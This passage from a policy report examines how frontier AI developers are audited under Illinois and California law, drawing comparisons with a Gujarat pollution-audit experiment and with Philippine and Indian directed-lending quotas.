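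Reports can also help legislators learn what to require next. California took its approach from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a policy of "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement California's law, explains that legislators who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, while those who wait for good evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law tries to solve this problem by letting companies design their own risk management, requiring them to disclose what they find, and giving the state some power to check it.

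This is a strong argument for reporting, but it holds only if the reports are good enough to compare. If one company calls a model dangerous when it helps a novice and another only when it helps an expert, the state can't tell from their summaries which model needs stronger safeguards. In Singer and colleagues' view, California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. They also think the state needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

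The quarterly summaries could be especially useful for this purpose because companies can tell the state things that would be unsafe to publish. But staff at the emergency services office must understand the summaries, ask questions and notice when one company's account differs from the others. American bank examiners took on more work when regulators stopped relying on banks' own files, and California would need more technical staff to do the same. Its Department of Technology must begin recommending updates to the law's main definitions by January 2027, so evidence from the first year could soon affect which developers the law covers.

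## Auditors chosen and paid by the audited firm

A regulator without enough technical staff can leave much of the checking to private auditors. But a firm that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one, and a lenient audit may be the cheapest way to meet the requirement.

A firm that chooses its auditor can get a favourable audit without bribery. Suppose it is unclear whether an AI developer has followed its own safety plan, and each qualified auditor, judging honestly, has a 30% chance of passing it. If the state assigned the auditor, the developer would pass 30% of the time. If the developer could ask five auditors for their views before hiring one, and their opinions were independent, the chance that at least one would pass it would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Real auditors share training and standards, so their opinions would be correlated and the developer would gain less.

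The auditor's own finances can also favor a lenient report. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $400,000 on each audit and hopes to do five more for the same client. If an adverse report raises the chance of losing that work by 50 percentage points, reporting honestly costs the auditor $1 million on average. If a false clean report would cost it $20 million in lost business once exposed, an auditor that cared only about money would report honestly when the chance of exposure was above 5%. A regulator can therefore encourage honest reports by taking the choice of auditor away from the client, which reduces the business an auditor expects to lose by being honest, or by checking the audits, which raises the chance of exposure.

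### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes how researchers tried both at once in Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat already required factories with a high potential to pollute to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose its own auditor and negotiated the fee. The system was strict on paper, since the regulator could close plants that broke the limits and disqualify auditors who reported falsely.

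The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed about half of them in a reformed system and left the rest under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
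- Independent technicians returned to a random sample of the plants and repeated some of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed better with the repeat checks earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke. Independent readings showed that 59% did, so at least 52% of all plants had passed when they should have failed. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the legal limit, which strongly suggests that many auditors were writing down whatever number would pass.

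The reform made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants in the reformed system also reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the fall came from the plants with the highest readings. The regulator tended to save its harshest penalties for extreme polluters, so those plants had the most to fear from a truthful report. The experiment introduced the changes as a package, so we can't separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of the fee and the repeat checks.

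### From smokestacks to AI models

The experiment is strong evidence that auditors who depend on their clients can produce false reports on a large scale, and that changing the auditors' terms of employment can prevent most of this false reporting. It does not show how often auditors of AI companies would report falsely.

An auditor who measures smoke can compare the reading with a legal limit, and a second team can repeat the measurement. Parts of an AI audit could be checked in a similar way. Another team could rerun a test on a stored copy of the model, or compare a company's claims about its testing with its computer logs. But two auditors might honestly disagree about whether the head of safety has enough authority to stop a release, so repeat checks would catch fewer false reports on questions of that kind.

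The auditors of AI companies may also have more to lose. The advocacy group Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* makes this argument by analogy with financial auditing, where the big accounting firms stake their reputations on the accounts they sign. Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, the energy company.

The example is also evidence against relying on reputation, because Andersen had an enormous reputation to protect and approved Enron's accounts anyway. Enron's bankruptcy then exposed the mistake, but a lenient audit of catastrophic AI risk may stay unexposed for decades if the disaster it should have warned about does not occur. Auditors therefore have less reason to fear exposure where that fear matters most.

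Gujarat's regulator could also act on what it learned. If it had ignored the truthful reports, plants would have had little reason to install cleaner equipment. Whether an AI audit changes a developer's behaviour will similarly depend on what happens after an unfavourable result.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois will require audits from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. No developer has yet gone through one of these audits, so there is no evidence on whether they are lenient or strict.

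Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have relevant experience and follow generally accepted auditing standards. Its report must name the staff who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain how the auditor manages those conflicts.

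These rules prevent a developer from hiring its own subsidiary or paying a bonus for a clean report, but they do not address the auditor's hope of repeat business. The Act lets the same auditor serve indefinitely and does not require auditors to be licensed. A developer that dislikes this year's report can hire another auditor next year without explaining why. The auditor might also sell the developer consulting services, unless a court decided that a consulting contract was a "financial interest", a term the Act does not define.

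The European Union's Digital Services Act is stricter on these points. The largest online platforms must have an independent audit every year, and they also choose and pay their auditors. But under Article 37 an auditor cannot have sold the platform related services in the 12 months before the audit, must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after it, and cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

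#### The scope of the audit

Under the text of the Illinois Act, the auditor examines compliance with only one section, although Cooley describes the audit as one of compliance with the Act. That section covers the safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk, and false statements about any of these. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so an auditor could find that a developer had complied even if the developer had failed to report a serious incident to the state.

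The gap is only partial, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, and the auditor must check whether the developer followed it. A federal substitute must require audits of incident reporting as well as risk assessments, even though Illinois doesn't itself require an audit of incident reporting.

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict copying and even note-taking. These restrictions make sense for security, because a stolen document about a model's weapons knowledge could do real damage. But an auditor without notes would struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputed.

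#### "Substantially complied"

The auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. That assessment includes whether senior staff have the power to carry out their safety duties. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the Act does not otherwise define internal controls.

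The word "substantially" sensibly lets an auditor overlook a web page that went up two days late, but it also lets a lenient auditor excuse more serious lapses. Suppose a developer promised 50 safety tests and ran 48. That is 96% of the tests, but the two it skipped may have been the only ones that checked whether the model would help with biological weapons. An auditor who wanted to keep the client could call this substantial compliance, even though a stricter auditor could call it a material deviation.

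Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a short summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself but must justify them as far as secrecy allows. DLA Piper found no provision that explicitly gives any state body a right to the full report. However, the Act exempts unredacted reports held by officials from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation.

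The 30 days start when the developer receives the report, but the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to deliver it. A developer that never had an audit could face a fine, but it is less clear whether a slow audit is a violation. If the developer hired its auditor in January 2028 and the report arrived in March 2029, the state would have to argue that the duty to retain an auditor annually implied a deadline.

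#### After an adverse report

An adverse report has no automatic consequence in Illinois. The developer doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations, fix the fault by a set deadline or delay its next model. The attorney general may sue a developer for failing to follow its framework, and the report would be a useful lead, but the state would still have to prove the violation.

An unfavorable report would also make some public statements riskier. If a company claimed to have kept every promise a month after its auditor told it otherwise, it could hardly argue that the claim was reasonable and made in good faith.

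The EU's rule for online platforms again goes further. A platform that receives anything less than a fully positive audit opinion has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or to explain in writing why it won't follow them.

Cooley warns developers that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. To lower its legal risk, a developer might fix its problems before the auditor arrives, which would also make its models safer. But it might also prefer an auditor who puts as little as possible in writing, which would lower the legal risk without making the models safer.

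### A clean report on a weak plan

Under the Illinois Act, a developer with a poor safety framework can pass a thorough audit. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework, and the Act lets the developer set its own thresholds.

Suppose two developers give their models the same 100 tasks that would help someone make a biological weapon. The first developer's framework requires extra safeguards if a model completes more than 20 of them, and the second's if it completes more than 60. Both models complete 40, and both developers release their models without the extra safeguards. The auditor should report a material deviation at the first company and compliance at the second, although the two models are equally dangerous by this test. More time and better access would make the auditor more confident in both findings but would not change them.

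An auditor could fail a framework that left out any of the ten required subjects. But the Act asks for recommendations on how the developer can improve its compliance, and a developer that follows a weak framework perfectly has no compliance to improve. The auditor may add that the threshold of 60 seems far too high, but it would be volunteering criticism of a client that decides whether to hire it again.

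Cooley expects more from these audits, including evidence that safeguards work in practice. Good auditors may well look for such evidence, particularly if doing so becomes the professional norm, but the statute does not require the report to cover it.

In 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which proposed a broader duty. According to the lawmakers' summary, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, large developers would have to retain a licensed organisation to verify that they follow their frameworks and to ensure "the adequacy of the framework and procedures". The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would certify these organisations and receive their audits. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft also included a three-year clause restricting state laws. The draft could therefore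 have replaced some state protections as well as adding federal ones.

In July the two representatives introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, based on one part of the draft. It would require independent audits of large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill went to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

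In the example of the two developers, an auditor who judged adequacy could object to the threshold of 60. However, adequacy is more a matter of opinion than compliance is. Two honest auditors would usually agree on whether a company ran a promised test but could easily disagree on whether 60 tasks out of 100 is too many. If legislators widen the audit to cover adequacy, the rules on who selects the auditor become more important, because a developer would gain more from choosing a sympathetic one.

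### Standards and registers for auditors

California has started with the auditors rather than the developers. Governor Gavin Newsom approved two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026, and neither requires developers to hire an auditor.

The first, set out in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for instance after misleading audit reports. Designated organisations will report their methods and any relevant changes in funding to the agency and the legislature each year.

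These organisations may accept payment from the company they assess, at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Limiting fees to market rates makes it harder to disguise a bribe as a generous fee, but it may do less to prevent fees that are too low. An auditor who competes mainly on price has to spend less time on each audit, and a developer that wants a superficial audit may be happy to pay little for one.

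The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know which tests are practical, and competitors have some reason to stop each other from getting lenient audits. But the companies also share an interest in cheap audits, so the criteria could simply reflect what the industry already does.

SB 813 makes audits optional but gives companies a reason to want one. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit carried out to the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The value of that evidence would depend on courts looking at what the auditor examined. If they gave much weight to the mere existence of an audit, a superficial one would provide cheap legal protection.

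The second law creates a public register of auditors. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set it up by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits covered by the law. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate an auditor, remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the requirements, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

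Registered auditors may not take on a client if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit. Earlier drafts would also have barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The summary of the final law mentions neither period, so an auditor could apparently seek a job with the client as soon as the audit ends.

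Virginia has ordered a study of whether to license auditors, and the Transparency Coalition expects legislators there to consider a bill in early 2027. The first Illinois audits will begin on the day of California's deadline for writing its criteria, a year before California's register has to exist. Developers will probably choose their first auditors without an official list from any state.

The White House accord has an earlier deadline, 31 December 2026, but only for the six companies to hire their auditors. As Stan reports, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on the last day. The companies also aim to hold their board reviews within a month of that date, when a newly hired auditor would have little to tell the directors.

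The table compares these arrangements with the reformed system in Gujarat.

| Scheme | Who must have an audit | Who chooses the auditor | Outside check on the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Plants with high potential to pollute | Researchers, at random | Repeat readings at a sample of plants |
| Illinois | Large frontier developers, from 2028 | The developer | No licence or regular repeat checks |
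| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | The client | State criteria due by 2028; compulsory register from 2029 |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Large frontier developers | The developer, from licensed organisations | Federal certification |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | The company | None in the published deadlines |

In every AI scheme in the table, the audited company chooses its auditor. Licensing can exclude incompetent auditors and give the rest a licence they would not want to lose. But the company can still pick the most lenient of those who qualify, as the factories in Gujarat did from a list of state-approved auditors.

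### How much an audit can establish

Two companies can both publish an "independent audit" even if one auditor read a few documents and the other spent months inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves.

At the first level, which they consider the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly assess a particular AI system. At the second, the auditor sees more confidential information, takes fewer of the company's statements on trust and looks at risks across the whole organisation. They recommend the first level as a starting point for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

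The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. The auditor would know, for example, that the company had not kept a more dangerous model on computers it never showed them. Brundage and colleagues want governments, companies and charities to fund research into the methods needed.

They also propose that auditors examine more than Illinois requires. Their four categories of risk are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, poor information security, and social harms such as addiction. Auditors would compare a company's practices with its own policies, the law, and industry best practice. The last comparison would reveal the problem with the threshold of 60 in the earlier example if most other companies used 20.

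The Illinois Act doesn't specify a level of assurance. It requires the developer to give the auditor access to whatever is reasonably necessary, which could support a fairly deep audit, but the two will have to agree on what counts as reasonably necessary. A developer looking for the cheapest audit would argue for the lowest level of assurance.

To limit shopping for auditors, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. A separate non-profit body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They take the idea from the board that has overseen American financial auditors since the Enron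 scandal.

Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain from a larger market for audits. But their proposals would make auditors' work more demanding, so self-interest at most partly explains the proposals.

### Too few auditors

The Illinois statute calls for auditors who have employed or contracted people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Few such people exist, and the AI companies employ many of them. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, goes further and calls the auditors described in the statute "a profession that does not exist".

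A shortage of auditors makes it harder for developers to shop around, but the auditors would also have few clients. An auditor with four large developers paying equal fees would lose a quarter of its income if one left, while a big accounting firm can survive the loss of almost any client. The specialist AI auditor is therefore in a weaker position to deliver bad news, even if its staff know far more about the subject.

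The usual remedies also become harder to apply. If a law limited an auditor to three years with a developer, and only three firms were qualified, each firm would know that the developer would soon return to it. Long waiting periods between jobs would keep some of the best people out of auditing. Brundage and colleagues recognise this tension and want the number of auditors to grow quickly without a fall in quality, partly through an accreditation programme with several grades. They also suggest that small specialist firms work together on a single audit, with one examining cybersecurity and another the developer's tests for weapons risks.

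### Gaming a series of audits

A competent and honest auditor can still miss something if the company knows when and how the auditor will check. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses a simulation to compare ways of catching companies that exploit this knowledge. A simulated firm reports a performance score over 12 rounds, and an auditor checks some of the reported scores against the true ones. The benchmark includes several methods of distorting the reports and several audit policies.

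When the firm knows which rounds the auditor will check, it can report honestly in those and exaggerate in the others. The auditor did not catch this under any of the audit policies Burnat and Davidson tested. Choosing the rounds at random made no difference if the firm saw the list in advance. When the auditor kept the list secret, in every run it caught the simple forms of cheating they tried.

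The firm can also hide an exaggeration by basing its report on few cases. An auditor can detect a five-point exaggeration in a report based on 1,000 cases, where the margin of error is about three points. With 100 cases the margin is about ten points, so the auditor can't distinguish the exaggeration from chance. A minimum sample size solves this problem, while more frequent audits don't, but it also flags honest firms that have little data.

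All of these results come from invented data, and the simulated firm follows fixed instructions instead of weighing costs and benefits. The results show which audit rules have loopholes, but not how often real companies would exploit them.

An Illinois auditor will look at records from the whole year, which is harder to prepare for than a single measurement. But if the auditor always asks for the same documents, a developer will learn to keep those in good order. Requesting a random selection of test records without notice would be a cheap improvement, and the auditor's right to all reasonably necessary materials seems broad enough to allow it.

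Audits also go out of date quickly because AI products change so fast. A clean report in January is little guide to a model released in June. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions no longer apply. A new model or a serious incident would prompt another review. Automated checks would track the fastest changes, and auditors would review slower-moving subjects, such as management, at regular intervals.

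### The case for private auditors

Despite these problems, Brundage and colleagues argue against relying entirely on government inspectors, because governments may lack the expertise and capacity, and may not keep up with the technology. A private auditing firm can offer salaries closer to those at AI companies. It can also change its methods within a few weeks when a new kind of attack appears, while an agency may need to revise a regulation first.

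Private auditors may also get better access than state agencies. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and hired security testers under strict contracts. They may be less willing to give the same material to a state agency, where a public records request or a change of government could expose it. One private audit could also satisfy several states, which would save money without reducing safety if the audit met the strictest of their standards.

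Inspectors have one clear advantage over private auditors, which is legal power. If a client withholds a document, a private auditor can complain in its report but can't compel the client to produce it.

None of the arguments for private auditors depends on the developer choosing them. The auditors in Gujarat were private firms before and during the reform, and many of the same people did the work. The reform changed who assigned them, how they were paid and whether anyone checked their readings.

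The best argument for letting the developer choose is that it may have legitimate objections to a particular auditor, which might also advise a competitor or have computer security too weak for documents about unreleased models. A state could let the developer reject auditors for stated reasons, then draw one at random from the rest. Even with only three qualified firms, a lenient report this year would not improve an auditor's chance of being drawn next year.

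Illinois also has part of what a central pool would need. The Act already charges each large developer a share of the cost of administering it, and legislators could add the cost of audits to that charge. Developers would still fund the audits, but the state would pay each auditor a fixed fee. Repeat checks would be the hardest part to copy, because every extra team that examines a developer's secrets could leak them. A second team could check a few randomly chosen findings on the developer's premises, which would expose much less than a second full audit.

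## What happened to lending after regulators changed the rules

Regulators can raise reported compliance with a lending quota by changing what counts towards it, even if banks make no new loans. The 2022 Philippine law kept the 25% quota and the 0.5% fine, but it changed which loans count, how much some of them count, and which funds the 25% applies to. Reported compliance rose from 11.9% of loanable funds at the end of 2019 to 192.4% in June 2024.

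Lending to farmers came to nearly twice banks' "loanable funds" because that term covers only part of the money banks have. It now means roughly the growth in a bank's deposits and certain borrowings since 18 August 2023, less reserves, according to Mondaq. The starting date used to be April 2010. Moving it removed thirteen years of new deposits from the calculation, but loans made with those deposits could still count.

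Amounts are in billions of pesos. The last column estimates what the ratio would have been without the reset by adding the newly counted funds to the P8.4 trillion that banks had in June 2023.

| Date | Counted | Loanable funds | Required, 25% | Reported ratio | Estimated ratio without the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | 734 | 6,174 | 1,543 | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| June 2022 | 848 | 8,230 | 2,060 | 10.3% | 10.3% |
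| June 2023 | 3,100 | 8,400 | 2,100 | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| June 2024 | 1,760 | 913 | 228 | 192.4% | 19% |
| June 2025 | 2,400 | 2,300 | 575 | 104.2% | 22% |
| June 2026 | 3,110 | 3,460 | 866 | 89.8% | 26% |

The June 2022 figures come from Ta-Asan's *Agriculture loans surge to P3.2 trillion* (2024), which gives the counted amount as P848 million, evidently a mistake for P848 billion. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from the Inquirer's *Banks ramped up agri lending in H1*, and later figures come from two articles by Cigaral, *Banks meet agri lending target* and *PH banks' farm lending tops P3T*.

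Without the reset, banks would have missed the quota in 2024 and 2025 even under the wider definition of farm lending, and would have barely met it in 2026.

### Separating new loans from new counting

Banks still used the old measure of loanable funds in the year to June 2023, so the jump from 10.3% to 36.4% came almost entirely from a rise of about P2.2 trillion in the amount counted toward the quota. Going by the growth rates the Inquirer gives, all bank lending in the country grew by only about P1 trillion that year. Even if all of that growth had gone to farmers, it would explain less than half of the increase. Banks can also count bonds, but the gap is so large that most of the increase was probably existing business that the new definition let them count.

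The tenfold weight on loans that benefit agrarian reform beneficiaries may account for some of the increase. At the end of 2021, banks had P50.9 billion in direct agrarian reform loans, according to the Agricultural Credit Policy Council. If all of these qualified for the full weight, they would count as P509 billion, which would add P458 billion to the total without any new lending. That would be about a fifth of the increase. The published totals don't show how much of the counted amount comes from the weight.

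Over the next year the ratio rose fivefold while the counted amount fell by more than P1.3 trillion. The fall is hard to explain, but banks may have stopped looking so hard for eligible loans once the requirement dropped from P2.1 trillion to P228 billion.

The reset alone would have brought the banking system into compliance. Banks had counted P852 billion under the old definition at the end of 2021, nearly four times what the law required in June 2024. The requirement did not pass P852 billion until about June 2026. It will keep growing as deposits grow, but it will probably stay below the P3.1 trillion that banks already count. If loanable funds keep rising by P1.2 trillion a year, the requirement will be about P2.6 trillion when the quota expires in July 2032.

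The reset also explains why the ratio has since fallen. If a bank has P100 billion in eligible loans and its deposits grow by P50 billion a year from the reference date, its ratio is 200% after one year, 100% after two and 50% after four, with no change in its farm lending. In Cigaral's *Philippine banks' lending to agriculture sector tops mandated minimum*, Ruben Carlo Asuncion, chief economist at Union Bank of the Philippines, instead attributed the fall to faster growth in lending to services, infrastructure and consumers. That may be true, but the ratio compares farm lending with funds raised since August 2023, not with other lending, so it would have fallen anyway.

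Between June 2024 and June 2026, while the main rules stayed the same, the amount counted toward the quota grew by 77%. Some of this growth is presumably new lending, but the quota is unlikely to have caused much of it, because a bank that already has three times the required amount gains nothing from counting another loan. Banks closer to the required amount may have responded more.

### Loans to farms on other measures

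Other statistics make it doubtful that banks really lent farmers several times as much. Outstanding bank loans to agriculture as an economic activity fell from P269.2 billion in 2019 to P255.4 billion in 2020, according to BusinessMirror. *Bank Lending to Agriculture 2023 Year-End Status Report* (Bustamante, 2024), a memorandum for the Agricultural Credit Policy Council, puts loans for agriculture, forestry and fishing at P173.8 billion at the end of 2023. The drop of about a third between 2020 and 2023 may not be real, because the two sources may classify loans differently.

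The memorandum also gives a much broader total of P944.4 billion, which covers processors, traders, transport and other businesses connected with farming. It includes P116 billion for information and communication, two thirds of the amount for farms, forests and fisheries themselves. Even the broader total is less than a third of what banks counted in June 2023.

Land Bank, the state bank that lends most to farmers, shows where the difference comes from. The loans it counted rose from P257.7 billion in June 2022 to P713.8 billion a year later, partly because the new figure included rural development, according to The Philippine Star's *Landbank's loan to agriculture sector reaches P714 billion in H1* (2023). Loans for public infrastructure such as highways, bridges and flood control made up P244.1 billion of the new total, and loans for "sustainable projects" another P167 billion. Together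 these two categories equal 90% of the increase, although some infrastructure had counted before. Loans for farm and fishery production, including processing and supplies, came to P107.8 billion, or 15% of the total.

At the end of 2023, LANDBANK counted P755.1 billion in loans (LANDBANK, 2024), while Bustamante puts its agricultural loans on the same date at P209.5 billion. The counted total nearly tripled in the year the definition changed, then grew only 2% in the next ten months, to P769.7 billion in October 2024, according to LANDBANK's *69% of loans support farmers and fishers*.

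The old definition was also an imprecise measure of help for small farmers. LANDBANK (2021) reported P237.6 billion in farm loans for 2020. Agribusiness companies got P142.8 billion of this, while small farmers and fishers, their cooperatives, and lenders that pass money on to them got P44 billion.

The ranking of banks has also reversed. In 2019, rural and cooperative banks exceeded the quota while the large banks missed it. In June 2026, the large banks reported qualifying credit equal to about 98% of their loanable funds, and the rural banks reported 66%. Rural and cooperative banks are probably still the more committed farm lenders. In 2024, agriculture made up 17% of their loans and at most 3% of other banks' loans, according to the Rural Bankers Research and Development Foundation's *Philippine Rural and Cooperative Banking System Quarterly Report 4th Quarter of 2024* (2025). The large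 banks have more highways and green projects to count toward the quota, and their deposits may have grown more slowly relative to their existing loans.

The tenfold weight probably helps the rural banks most. They had P9.3 billion in direct agrarian reform loans at the end of 2021, which would count as P93 billion at the full weight. Their total counted lending in June 2026 was P110 billion.

### The central bank's account

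Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas has presented the higher ratio as a success. In a report on 2023, it said the new law had "enabled banks to contribute to the development" of farming and rural areas. Tolentino, the Monetary Board member who had compared the old fines to a tax, said loans to farmers and agriculture had quadrupled in a year and banks were paying about a sixth as much in penalties, as Ta-Asan reported. The total counted toward the quota did nearly quadruple, but for the reasons above, the amount that reached farmers almost certainly did not.

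The central bank attributed the 2024 increase partly to the shorter period for calculating loanable funds, according to Ta-Asan's *Bank lending to agriculture sector hits P1.7 trillion* (2024). In March 2026, Pia Roman-Tayag, an assistant governor, also credited the government's promotion of environmental and social standards. She said that when the money went to sustainable finance, banks could lend more to a single borrower and keep no reserves against some funding (Edge Davao's *Banks boost Agri-Agra compliance as ESG adoption gains ground*, 2026). Those incentives could increase green lending even at banks that had already met the quota.

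The strongest argument for the reform is that banks could not meet the old quota, because farming was too small to absorb so much credit. The quota also rose whenever people in Manila deposited more money, even if farmers didn't need more credit.

Congress also changed the purpose of the law. The *Agriculture, Fisheries and Rural Development Financing Enhancement Act of 2022* is meant to help rural communities as a whole, so a loan for a rural hospital serves its purpose even if it does nothing for crop production. Tolentino argued that lending works better when it reaches the whole chain of businesses between the farm and the customer. Bustamante also thought this approach would make farm lending seem less risky to banks and encourage them to lend more.

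Congress could have widened the quota to include rural infrastructure and still required banks to finance more of it than before. Instead, the new calculation let banks as a whole comply with what they already had. In the central bank's survey for 2023, the farm quota was no longer banks' main compliance worry, as it had been a year earlier (The Philippine Star's *Anti-money laundering, sustainable finance are banks' top concerns*, 2024). If banks worry less about the quota, it is unlikely to be changing their lending much.

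Lower fines also mean less money for the programmes they fund. Under the 2022 law, 20% of penalties pay for training farmers and their organisations, and 75% go to a special fund. If the P5.7 billion that banks owed on the 2021 estimate fell to a sixth of that amount, these programmes would lose about P4.5 billion a year.

The law requires the Agricultural Credit Policy Council to review whether the permitted ways to comply meet rural communities' needs and to recommend changes to Congress. To do this, the council would need to know how many farm households received a loan and how much banks lent them before any multiplier was applied.

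### After the small-firm quota lapsed

From June 2008 to June 2018, the Philippines also required banks to put 8% of their loans into micro and small enterprises and 2% into medium-sized ones. Many banks paid penalties rather than take the risk of lending to these firms, according to the Inquirer's *Bank lending to MSMEs stuck below ideal levels* (2026).

At the end of 2025, micro and small firms had P238.5 billion in bank loans, or 1.96% of the total, according to Chan's *PHL banks' loans to micro, small and medium businesses up 5% at end-2025*. Under the old quota, banks would have had to lend them P971.5 billion.

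This P733 billion gap does not measure what the quota achieved. Many banks missed the target while it was in force, so some of the gap existed before 2018. The figure for 2025 also reflects a pandemic and seven years of growth in other kinds of lending. To estimate the effect of ending the quota, one would need to compare lending just before and after June 2018, preferably alongside lending to similar firms that the quota did not cover.

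Medium-sized firms had P336.4 billion, or 2.8% of bank loans, so banks now exceed the old 2% minimum though no law requires it. If the quota had still been in force, the central bank could have reported full compliance in 2025, and a reader might have credited the law for loans that banks were willing to make anyway. Rural and cooperative banks similarly have about 20% of their loans in micro and small firms, compared with 1.5% for the large banks.

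Since the quota ended, the government has tried to make small firms easier to lend to. The central bank launched a credit risk database in December 2020 and in 2022 required banks to adopt standard loan applications for smaller firms, according to Ollero's World Bank evaluation, *Philippines Financial Sector Reform DPF*. Lending to micro and small firms grew by 9.8% in 2025, but the total remains tiny for businesses that, with medium-sized firms, make up over 99% of the country's companies. A quota does not supply the collateral and formal financial records that Jonathan Ravelas, an adviser at an accounting firm, told Chan many of them lack.

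### Evidence that a mandate can add lending

The best evidence that directed credit can work comes from India, which also widened its definition of eligible firms. In January 1998, the government raised the limit on the plant and machinery that a "small-scale" firm could own from ₹6.5 million to ₹30 million. Loans to the larger firms that now qualified counted towards banks' 40% priority target. In January 2000, the government lowered the limit to ₹10 million, and many of these larger firms lost their eligibility.

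Banerjee and Duflo (2014), in *Do Firms Want to Borrow More?*, used the loan records of one Indian bank to study both changes. They compared firms that gained and then lost eligibility with smaller firms that were eligible throughout. A general economic boom in 1998 and slowdown in 2000 should have affected both groups.

Banerjee and Duflo looked at sales and profits as well as loans, because any firm will take a cheap loan and an increase in borrowing alone would not have proved much. Suppose a firm borrows ₹10 million from other lenders at 20% and has already made every investment that would earn more than that. If a bank offers it ₹2 million at 15%, it will repay some of its more expensive debt and produce no more than before. A firm that could not borrow as much as it wanted at 20% would use the bank loan to expand.

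Sales and profits at the newly eligible firms grew much faster after 1998 and slowed again after 2000. The smaller firms' growth did not change at either date. Banerjee and Duflo found no evidence that firms were merely replacing other borrowing, and concluded that many had been severely short of credit and could earn very high returns on additional credit.

The reversal makes this result unusually convincing, because any other explanation would have to account for a boom among medium-sized firms that started when they became eligible and faded when they lost eligibility. But the study covers one bank and firms that were already its customers, so it is weaker evidence about businesses that no bank will serve. The bank may also have lent less to borrowers outside both groups, so although the firms' extra production was real, the country's total credit may have grown by less than their loans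 did.

When India widened its definition of priority lending, banks could count their existing loans to medium-sized firms, just as Philippine banks could later count loans for highways. But some of the newly eligible Indian firms badly needed credit, and India did not shrink the lending base at the same time. Banks still needed priority loans equal to 40% of their credit, so a new loan to a medium-sized firm could help them meet the quota. In the Philippines, the reset left most banks with little use for another eligible loan.

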